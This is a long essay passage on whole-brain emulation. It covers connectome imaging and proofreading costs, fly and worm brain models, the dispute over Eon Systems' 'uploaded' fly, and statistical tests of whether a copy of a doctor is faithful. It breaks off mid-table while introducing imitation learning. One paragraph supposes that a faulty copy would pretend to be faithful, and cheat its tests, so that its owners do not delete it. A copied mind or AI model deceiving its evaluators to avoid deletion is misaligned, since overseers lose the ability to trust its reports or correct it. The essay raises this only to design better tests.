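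Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of slicing it thinner. Researchers soak fixed tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly, usually by 4 to 16 times in each direction. An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects closer than about 250 nanometres, but after sixteenfold expansion that limit corresponds to about 16 nanometres in the original tissue. Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins to reveal some of the chemistry that electron microscopes can't show, such as whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory.

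Each label shows only the protein it was designed for, and some labels never reach their targets. Expansion also makes the samples bulky. A 1.2-litre brain expanded sixteenfold in each dimension would become almost five cubic metres of gel.

### Taking the pictures

The microscopes produce a stack of digital images made of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Resolving synapses properly requires voxels 10 to 20 nanometres across. Anything much smaller is hard to see. Gap junctions, which carry current directly from one neuron to another, are channels only about 2 nanometres wide, so maps made with electron microscopes miss many of them.

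The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 and, allowing for downtime, record 100 to 200 million voxels a second. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels 10 nanometres wide. Twenty such microscopes would need about four years to image it at the higher rate.

LICONN, an expansion method published in 2025, records about 17 million voxels a second on a standard microscope and took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, imaging a mouse brain would take one microscope about 370 years, compared with 80 years for one of the electron microscopes. But the electron microscopes cost up to $10 million each, much more than a standard microscope, and few laboratories have several.

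### Tracing the cells and correcting the mistakes

Software then has to reconstruct the neurons from the pictures. It starts by lining up each picture with the next, and the best programs misalign as few as 0.06% of neighbouring pairs. Even at that rate, an axon one millimetre long that runs straight through sections 20 nanometres thick would cross about 30 misaligned pairs, because it appears in 50,000 pictures. Many axons in a human brain are centimetres long and would cross many more.

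Another program then follows each cell from picture to picture. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one such program, a flood-filling network, which starts at one pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object. It can make a split error, breaking one neuron into pieces, or a merge error, joining two neurons into one. A single split near the cell body can remove thousands of connections from the map, and a merge adds thousands that never existed.

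These errors probably wouldn't be spread evenly. Thin axons are the hardest to follow, and the neurons that release serotonin have many long, thin, branching ones. A map could be accurate on average and still miss a large share of these neurons' connections, and serotonin seems to affect how much people mind hurting others.

People correct the mistakes by hand, which is called proofreading. When researchers traced a sample of fly neurons by hand in 2018, each took about 11 hours. For FlyWire, the first map of a whole adult fly brain, software traced the neurons first and people then spent about 33 working years correcting the result, which is less than half an hour per neuron. Mammalian neurons are harder to proofread. Correcting the nearby branches of one large neuron in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour.

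Google's newest system, PATHFINDER, reportedly lets people proofread 84 times as fast. That figure comes from a preprint that used very good images, and it may not hold for other data. Januszewski and Jain still say that checking and annotating a fly brain takes years of human effort.

Barcoding might avoid much of this work. Engineers would use viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, and could then match two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them was lost. With 25 proteins, each present or absent, there are about 34 million (2²⁵) combinations. Roughly 2,500 neurons in a human brain would share each combination, but they would rarely be close enough to confuse. The difficulty is getting the viruses into enough neurons, since one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20% of them. The doctor would also have to receive the viruses while she was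 alive.

### The maps so far

| Tissue | Date | Volume (mm³) | Neurons | Neurons people have proofread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole animal | 1986 | 0.002 | About 300 | All, traced by hand |
| Female fly brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | 0.04 | 139,255 | Nearly all |
| Human temporal cortex | 2024 | About 1 | About 16,000 | 104 |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | 2025 | 1 | 84,000 to 120,000 | About 1,700 |
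| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 0.054 | Over 166,000 | Nearly all |

The male fly map, published in September 2026, is the largest so far by number of neurons. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eye to the leg muscles. The mouse map has fewer neurons but far more synapses, about 523 million, most of which were identified by software and haven't been checked by anyone.

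Even simple counts differ between sources. Januszewski and Jain give 125 million connections for the male fly, while International Business Times gives more than 300 million. One reason may be that a fly synapse often has one sender and several receivers, so it can count as one connection or several. For the mouse, Reuters' *Scientists produce painstaking wiring diagram of a mouse's brain* (2025) gives 84,000 neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues give about 120,000.

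The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that researchers want to map many more flies, because a few maps can't show how much individuals normally differ. Similarly, if the doctor's map showed an unusual pattern in the frontal lobe, engineers without maps of other people would have little evidence to tell whether it was part of her character or a tracing error.

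The next vertebrate will probably be the larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent. Several laboratories have imaged its whole brain and are proofreading the results. Google's team has released a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring and activity of one fish's brain. Current projects in mice aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of the brain.

### Scaling up to a human

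The human fragment contains about 0.00007% of a brain, so a whole brain would be about 1.4 million times as large. It has about the same volume as the mouse fragment, whose data takes up 1.6 petabytes, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. If human tissue takes as much space to record, the whole brain would need

1.4 million × 1.6 petabytes ≈ 2.3 million petabytes, or 2.3 zettabytes.

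Zanichelli and colleagues arrive at a similar figure, 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, from the size of the voxels. The world's digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. However, software can now compress such images by up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing. That would reduce the total to about 18 exabytes, which the largest technology companies could probably store.

The list of synapses would take up only about a petabyte. Engineers could in principle delete the pictures once they had the list, but that would destroy the only record of what the list leaves out before anyone knew whether that information mattered.

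Time and money are more serious obstacles than storage. The table below uses the electron microscopes' best rate, 200 million voxels a second, for both brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a microscope costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (mm³) | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Microscope-years | 80 | 190,000 |
| Cost of imaging | $0.7 to $3.5 billion | $1.7 to $8.3 trillion |
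| Cost of proofreading | $1 to $28 billion | $1.2 to $34 trillion |

The lower proofreading figure for the mouse is a published estimate, which I scaled by neuron count to get the human figure. The higher figures assume that every neuron costs $400 to proofread. That is too high for most neurons, because it is based on large cortical neurons, which are among the hardest to trace. However, it covers only each cell's nearby branches. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement held throughout the brain, proofreading a human brain would cost between $15 billion and $400 billion.

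Imaging a human brain would take about 9,500 years with twenty microscopes. Finishing in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of mapping a neuron from start to finish has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

None of this is physically impossible, and a technology can become 10,000 times cheaper, as genome sequencing did. But in September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still described modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons as out of reach.

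### What the map leaves out

One of the simplest rules for what a neuron does with its input is called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each incoming signal raises the neuron's voltage *u*, which then leaks back towards its resting level *u*₀:

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*₀) + *RI*.

Here *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the resistance of the cell's membrane, and the time constant *τ* determines how slowly the voltage *u* leaks away. When *u* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *u* drops back.

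An electron microscope doesn't show *τ*, *R*, *u*₀ or the threshold. Two neurons could have the same shape and connections but different values of *τ*. Suppose both fire at 10 millivolts above rest, and each receives two 7-millivolt signals 20 milliseconds apart. In a neuron with a *τ* of 10 milliseconds, only about 1 millivolt of the first signal is left when the second arrives, so the total is 8 millivolts and the neuron doesn't fire. If *τ* is 40 milliseconds, about 4 millivolts are left, so the total is 11 and the neuron fires.

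Researchers can measure such properties with a patch clamp, a glass electrode sealed onto one living cell, but the work is too slow and skilled to do for 86 billion cells. They can instead measure a few cells of each type and assume that the rest are similar, or adjust the unknown values until the model does something they already know the brain does. Neuromodulators make both methods harder because they change the properties from one minute to the next.

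### Two models of the fly

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) took the first approach to an extreme. They built a leaky integrate-and-fire model of more than 127,000 neurons in the FlyWire map and gave every neuron the same electrical properties, which they took from earlier work. For the strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, they used

*w*ᵢⱼ = *W* *s*ᵢ *n*ᵢⱼ,

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses and *s*ᵢ is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had guessed the sign from the look of the synapses. The only number they fitted was *W*, which is the same for the whole brain. They adjusted it until strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

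Even with so little tuning, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes, which ones a fly needs to feed, and which circuit makes it groom its antennae. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's predictions matched 91% of 164 experimental results. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons discourages feeding, and later experiments supported this.

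Shiu helped write that report. The 91% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were. If most of the neurons tested had no effect on feeding, a model that always predicted no effect would also score well. But researchers confirmed several of the predictions in living flies, so the wiring contains a good deal of information about these behaviours.

Shiu now works with Eon Systems, which has since connected the model to a simulated body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes what the model leaves out, including the shapes of neurons, most of their ion channels, learning, hormones and internal states, so in the model a hungry fly and a full one would respond to sugar in the same way. The model also treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals. Because its neurons are silent until something stimulates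 them, inhibition can't lower their background activity as it does in a living brain.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in the part of the fly's brain that detects movement. Their model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns. The wiring came from microscope images, and gene activity helped show which connections excite and which inhibit. The team used training to set the time constants, resting voltages and connection strengths, with all cells of a type sharing the same values. They ran clips from an animated film through the model and adjusted these values until another program could work out from the model's activity how each part of the scene was moving.

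The team gave the model no data on how individual neurons behave, but many of its neurons came to respond like their counterparts in real flies. Some responded to light and others to dark, and the cells known as T4 and T5 responded to movement in particular directions. When the team scrambled the wiring or the signs, much of this resemblance disappeared. The model covers only vision and leaves out spikes, neuromodulators, learning and differences between cells of the same type.

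This method worked because biologists know what the fly's motion detectors are for. To use it for the doctor's moral judgement, engineers would need a task to train the model on. If the task were "treat patients well", they would have to define good treatment, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary. They could instead train the model to match recordings of her choices, but it would have some of the weaknesses of a behavioural copy.

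### How many neurons to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how far wiring alone determines activity. They used pairs of artificial networks: a teacher, which stood in for a real brain, and a student with the same wiring but unknown cell properties. When the student was trained to do the teacher's task, its neural activity often remained quite different from the teacher's. Training it to match the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons largely removed these differences, and the student could then predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

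Recording a few neurons can reveal much about the rest of a network, because neurons in a network don't vary independently. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is mostly a mixture of 20 patterns, recording a few dozen well-chosen neurons may be enough to work out the mixture. This is encouraging for emulation, since nobody will record all of a human brain.

But the student had the right wiring and the right kind of equations, and lacked only some of the numbers. A model of the doctor would have errors in its wiring, and its equations would leave out much of the biology. Recordings also cover only what her brain does while it is being recorded, so a month of them in the clinic might determine the patterns that matter there but not how she would respond to absolute power.

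Zanichelli and colleagues are less optimistic about passive recording. They argue that many different settings can fit the same recordings, so researchers need to stimulate neurons and watch what happens. In the fly, the map makes this easier, because only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion possible pairs of neurons are connected, which leaves about two million to test. In people, the usual way of stimulating neurons would require altering the doctor's neurons to respond to light.

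Even without stimulation, researchers can record at most about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, and far fewer in a person. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning the rules by which structure predicts function in small animals, then applying them to large ones. An early example of such a rule is the link between synapse size and strength in mouse cortex. If the rules missed a difference between species, the resulting errors would be systematic, affecting every cell of a given type.

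### Running the model

Starting a model is easy once somebody has filled in the missing numbers. Within days of the male fly map's release, hobbyists were using it to play the video game DOOM, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. They chose for themselves which cells would make the player walk, turn and shoot.

For larger brains, memory is a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simply modelled neuron and its synapses need 15 to 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes, while a leading AI chip holds 288 gigabytes. A human brain, with 86 billion neurons, would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or about 4,500 to 9,000 chips. The 2026 memo's estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips is higher, but within a factor of ten. If a faithful copy needed much more detail, these numbers would be far too low.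 Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing speed needed for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations a second, depending on the level of detail.

A running model also needs rules for how its synapses change. With fixed synapses, the doctor's copy could not form lasting memories, so she would forget each new patient by the next morning. A scan captures the brain at one instant and doesn't show these rules directly. In 2026, researchers published work on the elephantnose fish that combined a map of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain how one circuit learns. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate so far.

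### Why nobody has emulated the worm

Neither a lack of computing power nor a missing wiring diagram can explain the failure to emulate *C. elegans*. The worm has about 300 neurons, which a laptop can simulate, and John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring in 1986. The project took them about 15 years. They had bought a computer to help, but it had 64 kilobytes of memory, and they ended up tracing the neurons on photographic prints with coloured pens.

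Their map combined data from several worms, so it didn't describe any particular one. Worms have nearly the same neurons in the same places, but later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

Finding out what the neurons do is harder. Many respond with gradual changes in voltage rather than spikes, so the standard models for other animals don't suit them. To measure a cell directly, researchers have to hold the worm still and cut through its tough skin, and they can record only one or a few cells at a time. Recordings of freely moving worms cover about 150 neurons but sample them less than twice a second. The worm also has more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, which can act without a synapse, and the signalling atlas found that wiring alone predicts the worm's neural activity poorly.

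OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, tried to simulate the whole worm, from ion channels to muscles. Its builders had measurements for only a few of the channels, and for many of the rest they used data from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals went from the nervous system to the body and not back, so the worm couldn't sense what it touched.

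BAAIWorm (2024) closed that loop. It models 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food as real ones do. But its builders checked only five of the neurons against direct electrical recordings. They optimized the properties of the synapses until the activity looked right, and different settings might have matched equally well. The model also does little besides travel towards food.

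Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the worms' biology. The networks predicted the worms' activity for up to about 20 seconds. The team estimated that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from around 8,400 worms. Even a network trained on that many would be a model of worms in general, and it would imitate their activity without reproducing its causes.

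Newer models of the circuits for crawling match the recordings better, but they cover only part of the nervous system. None of this work has produced a single model of a worm that feeds, sleeps, learns and avoids danger.

The worm may be a misleading guide to larger animals if single neurons matter less in bigger brains. Shiu's fly model, which made useful predictions with 127,000 identical neurons, gives that idea some support. But those predictions were about feeding and grooming, and nobody has tested whether the model can reproduce everything a fly does.

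Another explanation is organizational. Hundreds of laboratories study the worm, but they collect data in different formats for different purposes, and no single group has all the skills that an emulation needs. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron in turn and measuring how the others respond, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. The results would supply many of the missing numbers, but researchers would still need to agree on what a simulated worm must do to count as an emulation, which they haven't yet done.

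## How to tell whether a copy is faithful

In March 2026 two executives of Eon Systems posted videos of a virtual fruit fly. It walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, then goes on to eat, while a cloud of dots representing its brain flickers. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, he called it "a real uploaded animal" and stood by the claim after a reporter passed on outside experts' objections.

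There was no agreed test that could settle the argument. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues had listed the lack of standard criteria for judging emulations as one of the field's main problems. Anyone who copied the doctor would have the same problem, with more at stake.

### How the virtual fly worked

The fly runs in a loop, which Eon Systems described in a blog post two days after Andregg's announcement:

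1. Something happens to the fly's virtual body. If a leg touches sugar, the program activates the sugar-sensing neurons in a model of the brain. If virtual dust lands on the antennae, it activates the neurons that sense touch there.
2. The brain model, which is Shiu's simplified model of the fly, runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon's engineers picked by hand. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Two of them control turning, another sets the walking speed, and others start grooming. A motor neuron for the proboscis starts feeding.
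4. Ready-made controllers turn these signals into movements. The movements change what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

The body came from an existing project called NeuroMechFly. It has 87 joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Its walking controller had already learned to imitate real flies, so the brain model only has to signal "forward" or "left", and the controller coordinates the six legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon's model includes none of them.

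Eon's engineers compare this arrangement to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. They acknowledge that they used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups, and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Some behaviours may also be too fast for a loop that updates every 15 milliseconds. The engineers describe the activity in the visual system as somewhat "decorative", because it has little influence on what the fly does. For example, an approaching object can activate the brain model's escape neurons, but the body doesn't flee. They add that the results don't prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

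The announcement had been much less careful. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but neither the reporter at The Verge nor Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist he consulted, could find an explanation of the figure in the blog post. It may be the share of 164 experimental results that Shiu's brain model had matched in 2024. If so, it describes a model that had no body at the time, and doesn't measure how well the virtual fly behaves. Bates also pointed out that the virtual fly doesn't fly.

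### Whether uploading comes in degrees

Andregg told his critics, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept". He conceded that the fly wasn't a perfect replica and described different levels of upload. In an interview for The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the digital fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

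Andregg is right that copies can be more or less faithful. But Zeleznikow-Johnston, who led the survey of neuroscientists on memory, objected that if any model with some real wiring is a partial upload, then Shiu's brain model was one before Eon gave it a body, and so were many other models that nobody has called uploads. In his view, an upload should do everything the original could do, including in situations the original had never faced.

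Saying that a copy is faithful to some degree is more useful with a scale for measuring it. Zanichelli and colleagues propose several scales for a model's outputs, covering how complex its behaviour is, whether it can handle unfamiliar situations, how long it can go on learning, and how much of an individual's personality it has. Eon's fly would score near the bottom for learning, since its synapses never change. It can't be scored for personality, because there was no single original. The brain map came from one fly, the body came from another, and the model of the visual system is a template based on many repeated circuits. Eon says it is drafting its own framework for specifying fidelity.

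### Why the video is weak evidence

The Carboncopies Foundation's main complaint in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* is that a capable body can hide flaws in the brain model. If the brain model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the walking controller can still turn it into a proper step. The virtual world also presents one task at a time, so there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Zeleznikow-Johnston made the same point with a three-rule script: groom if dusty, eat if touching sugar, and otherwise walk forward. He thought a fly following this script would look much the same on screen.

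The brain model may still have been doing something useful. Eon's engineers chose neurons whose roles biologists had worked out in living flies, and experiments had already confirmed some of the model's predictions. But the video adds almost nothing to that earlier evidence. By Bayes' rule, what we see should change our opinion only if it is more likely under one explanation than another:

odds after watching = odds before × P(video | faithful brain) / P(video | script).

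If a faithful brain model and an unfaithful one would produce the same video, the likelihood ratio is 1, so someone who gave the model a 5% chance of being faithful before watching should still give it 5% afterwards.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues released what they called a digital sphinx, which connected the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, to a virtual fly's body. The Transmitter reports that they began the project in December 2025 and hurried to finish it after seeing Eon's video.

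The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and body and how fast they were changing. Brunton's team connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally responded to touch or smell. The signals then spread through a model of the worm's nervous system. An artificial neural network read the worm's motor neurons and controlled 42 actuators in the fly's legs.

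The team trained this last network by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that here rewarded the program for matching the joint movements of real walking flies. They left the worm's connections and the random links to its senses unchanged. After training, the sphinx walked very realistically and coordinated its six legs as a fly does.

This couldn't have been because worms know how to walk. They have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in its whole body. The worm's wiring only had to supply a varied mixture of signals. As the legs swing back and forth, the sensor readings rise and fall, and the worm's neurons respond with many different rhythms. If *x*(*t*) is this mixture of activity at time *t* and *y*(*t*) is the leg movement that the team wants, training has to find a function *f* for which

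*f*(*x*(*t*)) ≈ *y*(*t*).

When *x* is varied enough and *f* is flexible enough, such a function can exist no matter what produced *x*. Brunton and her colleagues think a randomly connected network would have done equally well.

The sphinx therefore shows that lifelike behaviour doesn't require a lifelike brain, because it walks like a fly and we know its brain is wrong. It doesn't show that Eon's brain model is wrong. Eon's engineers used neurons with known roles and set their effects by hand, which leaves less room for training to make up for a meaningless brain. But their walking controller was trained in advance, so we can learn no more about their fly's brain from its good walking than we can about the sphinx's.

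Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the sphinx suggests a control experiment, in which researchers replace the real connectome with a randomly wired one and see whether the animal behaves just as well. If it does, they can't credit the real wiring for the behavior. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, suspects that a random network connected to the same body Eon used might make it walk too. Eon hadn't published enough detail for him to tell whether its model was any better than a random network.

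The version of DOOM was one of many demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly's map in September. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most such projects with available source code had no complete loop from sensing to movement. Some put a very flexible trained program on top of the connectome, as Brunton had. The creator of one demonstration, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said he had trained it so heavily on a single track that it couldn't play the others. It also barely used its eyes, and a viewer who saw it play only that track couldn't have detected either problem.

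### Five tests of a copy

A second track would have exposed the Beat Saber fly, but a better fake might have played that as well. Here are five possible tests, starting with the weakest:

| Test | What it would mean for a fly |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in familiar settings | The model walks, grooms and feeds when a fly would |
| Behaviour in new settings | It still acts like a fly in situations its builders never used |
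| Internal activity | Its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's |
| Response to interference | Silencing the same neuron has the same effect on both |
| Individual traits and memories | It knows what this particular fly learned |

Some researchers would judge a copy by its behaviour alone if the match were close enough. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) proposes predictive models that needn't explicitly describe how the parts of a brain interact. It counts a model as sufficiently accurate when nobody can tell its output from the living system's. Carboncopies disagrees, at least for copies of people. It holds that a robot can succeed at finding its way through a maze by any method, but an emulation has to do so for the same internal reasons as the original.

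We can't compare a copy with its original in every possible situation. If we could, we wouldn't need to know the internal causes of its choices to predict them. The copying argument is about situations that nobody has tested, and a match between internal causes is some reason to expect the behaviour to keep matching there. Carboncopies therefore has the better standard for a copy of the doctor.

**Familiar behaviour** is easy to fake. Zeleznikow-Johnston's three rules might be enough to produce it, and a worm's brain did produce it with the right training. Checking behaviour can still show that a model is bad, for example if a simulated fly ignores sugar when it is hungry.

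**New situations** expose models that have only memorized the old ones. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a plausible answer, while an emulation of the person's brain would remember the event or report that it couldn't. For a fair test, somebody other than the builders should choose the situations and not show them to the builders in advance. A false copy could still pass if it had learned general rules that happened to hold in every situation tested. Like the crab and lobster models, it might also match its original until a drug revealed the difference.

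**Internal activity** is harder to fake. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. Carboncopies asks whether a digital fly has the same compass and whether its activity matches a living fly's when neither fly is performing a task, a test the sphinx would fail.

Engineers need to keep some recordings back to test the model, or it may pass only because they fitted it to those same recordings. Even a model that predicts new recordings can be wrong about which neurons drive which. Suppose neurons B and C always fire just after neuron A. A may drive both, or A may drive B and B may drive C. A model with either arrangement could match the recordings.

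Interference can separate the two. If researchers silence neuron B, neuron C will go quiet only if B was driving it. *C. elegans* is the easiest animal to test this way, because modellers can use Randi and colleagues' atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulated one simulated neuron at a time, waited for the rest to settle, and subtracted each neuron's resting level from its new one. The resulting grid of effects can be compared with the grid from living worms.

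A false copy could respond correctly to each change made alone and still respond wrongly when two are made together. At the pace of Randi's experiment, one stimulation every 30 seconds, stimulating each of the worm's 302 neurons once would take about two and a half hours. Stimulating every pair would take 16 days, and every group of three more than four years. In a human brain, even stimulating every neuron once isn't feasible, so engineers would have to test a few kinds of interference that they thought mattered.

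A model could also pass all four of these tests without matching the particular individual who was scanned. Flies have very similar brains, so a good model of one fly will behave much like any other fly. To check for **individual memories**, researchers could train each of 20 flies to avoid one of two smells, chosen by coin toss. They would then scan all the flies and give the scans to modellers who didn't know which smell each fly had been trained to avoid. A generic model would avoid the same smell every time. Modellers who were only guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. Nobody has done this with flies, and at present making 20 complete brain maps would take a very long time.

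A copy that passes this last test still needs to pass the others. Someone who had read all the doctor's letters could answer many questions about her childhood, and a model could have her memories but lack her patience. The test is strongest when a copy has passed the other four, because it then rules out the main remaining possibility, that it is a good copy of the wrong person.

### Comparing choices with the doctor's own

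To test whether the copy has the doctor's values, we could give them both the same moral dilemmas, all new to them, and count how often they agree. Even a perfect copy wouldn't agree with her every time, because on a close question she might herself choose one way on Monday and the other on Friday.

Her own consistency tells us what score to expect. Suppose she would make her favoured choice in a dilemma with probability *p* each time she met it. If her answers on two occasions are independent, the probability that they agree is

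*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

With *p* at 0.9, she would agree with her own earlier answers 82% of the time, and a perfect copy would agree with her equally often. Testers who expected 100% would reject the perfect copy. To estimate how often she agrees with herself, testers would have to give her some of the dilemmas twice, far enough apart that she had forgotten her first answers but not so far apart that she had changed.

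A perfect copy would hesitate as she does and score at most 82%, but a copy that always made her favoured choice would score 90%. The second copy would score higher because it lacks her doubts, so a score well above her own consistency is also a warning sign.

Testers would also need to know how often she agrees with other people, because most kind doctors would give the same answer to an easy dilemma. Suppose she agrees with herself 82% of the time, with her copy 80% and with a colleague 76%. The copy then scores only four points higher than the colleague, out of a possible six.

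Counting how often a copy agrees with the original is a poor way to find the errors that matter most. Suppose that in close dilemmas the doctor puts a stranger first 60% of the time, while a faulty copy does so 50% of the time. If the doctor faced the same dilemmas twice, she would agree with herself in 52% of them, and the copy would agree with her in 50%. Testers would need about 10,000 choices in each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting that two-point gap. If they instead counted how often each woman put the stranger first, they would need only about 400 choices from each to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 50%. So the testers should decide beforehand which changes would worry them, such as less effort for strangers or more caution about causing pain, and measure each directly.

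The choices should have real consequences where possible, as they did for Crockett's and Lockwood's volunteers, because a copy could give generous answers on a questionnaire but still be lazy when she had to do the work.

### Two problems with testing a person

The scan would kill the doctor, so she would have to answer the dilemmas beforehand. Her copy might then remember her answers and repeat them, even if an error in the scan had changed what the copy cared about.

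Testers could avoid this by dividing a large set of dilemmas at random, giving one half to the doctor before the scan and the other half to the copy afterwards. They couldn't compare the answers one by one, but they could compare how often each woman put a stranger first. Alternatively, they could question the doctor in her last few minutes, which the copy probably wouldn't remember. But a woman who is about to die for an experiment may not choose as she does on an ordinary day.

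A faulty copy may also be very good at pretending to be faithful. She has the doctor's memories, so she knows better than anyone else what the doctor would have said. If her owners delete copies that fail, she has a strong reason to say it. A copy who had lost some of the doctor's honesty would find it easier to cheat. Watching her at ordinary work without telling her which days counted as tests would help, although she would probably guess that somebody was watching.

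A test that interferes with the brain might be harder for the copy to cheat, since she would have to predict her own reactions as well as her original's opinions. Before the scan, the doctor could make choices after a night without sleep or a dose of citalopram. Engineers would then simulate the same conditions in the copy. If an error in the copy's serotonin system cancelled another error on an ordinary day, the two might stop cancelling under the drug, and her choices would shift by more or less than the doctor's had. The test would be rather crude, because people's choices vary anyway and the simulated drug may itself be wrong. It would also check only a few of the systems that could have gone wrong.

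### Situations nobody can test

The doctor has never governed a country, so there is no record of her choices in office to compare with the copy's. Her owners could ask her before the scan what she would do with absolute power. But she would be predicting her behavior without having held such power, and the copy could give the same answer and be just as wrong.

They could instead put the copy into a simulated palace as many times as they liked, but they couldn't do the same with the original. If the copy arrested a newspaper editor, they wouldn't know whether the fault came from the copying or from the doctor herself. If the copy behaved well and believed the simulation was real, they could be more confident about using her, but they still wouldn't have shown that she was a faithful copy.

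Rare events also need far more trials than the 300 that would rule out an abuse rate of 1%. To rule out abuse in one crisis out of 10,000, her owners would need about 30,000 simulated crises. Whoever wrote the simulation would have to imagine them all, and a real crisis might combine a threat to her children, a week without sleep and an offer that nobody had thought of.

Tests of her internal activity don't fill this gap completely. They would compare it with recordings from a living woman in ordinary conditions, and a part of the brain that becomes important only in extreme fear may hardly show up in those recordings. Animal experiments could test whether the copying method works under such conditions. Researchers could record a mouse's brain activity when it was calm and when it was terrified, scan its brain, and give the modellers only the calm recordings. If the emulation then predicted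 the terrified ones, that would be a good reason to trust the method with a person's fear, though no experiment on a mouse can show what a person would do with absolute power.

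## Copying a person from behaviour alone

Emulating the doctor would require a scan that kills her and equipment that nobody can afford. Watching her would be much cheaper. Moravec imagined a spectacle-like computer whose makers load it with its owner's genetic make-up, any available facts about the owner's life and what all human minds have in common. It learns the rest by watching and listening. When the owner dies, it moves into a mechanical body and takes over the owner's life and responsibilities.

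The idea is less far-fetched now than it was in 1986. Large language models have learned a lot about people in general from the text people have written, and researchers have begun adding details about particular individuals.

### Learning to predict the next action

Imitation learning means training a model to act like somebody by having it predict what that person did. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe how this works with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers:

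1. Engineers collect a record of situations *x* and the action *a* that the person took in each.
2. The network takes in one situation and gives every possible action a probability, *q*(*a* | *x*).
3. The training program adjusts the numbers slightly, so that the action the person really took gets a higher probability.
4. After many rounds of this, the engineers give the network new situations and let it act on its predictions.

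Training usually maximises the average of log *q*(*a* | *x*) over the whole record. If the doctor stays late for a certain kind of patient nine times out of ten, this average is highest when the network gives staying late a probability of 0.9 for those patients. An ideal imitator would therefore make each choice as often as she does in the same situation, including the choices she rarely makes.

The trouble starts in step 4. Suppose the record shows when the doctor told patients that they were dying:

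| | Did the patient want to know? | Did hospital policy require telling? | Did she tell them? |
|---|---|---|---|
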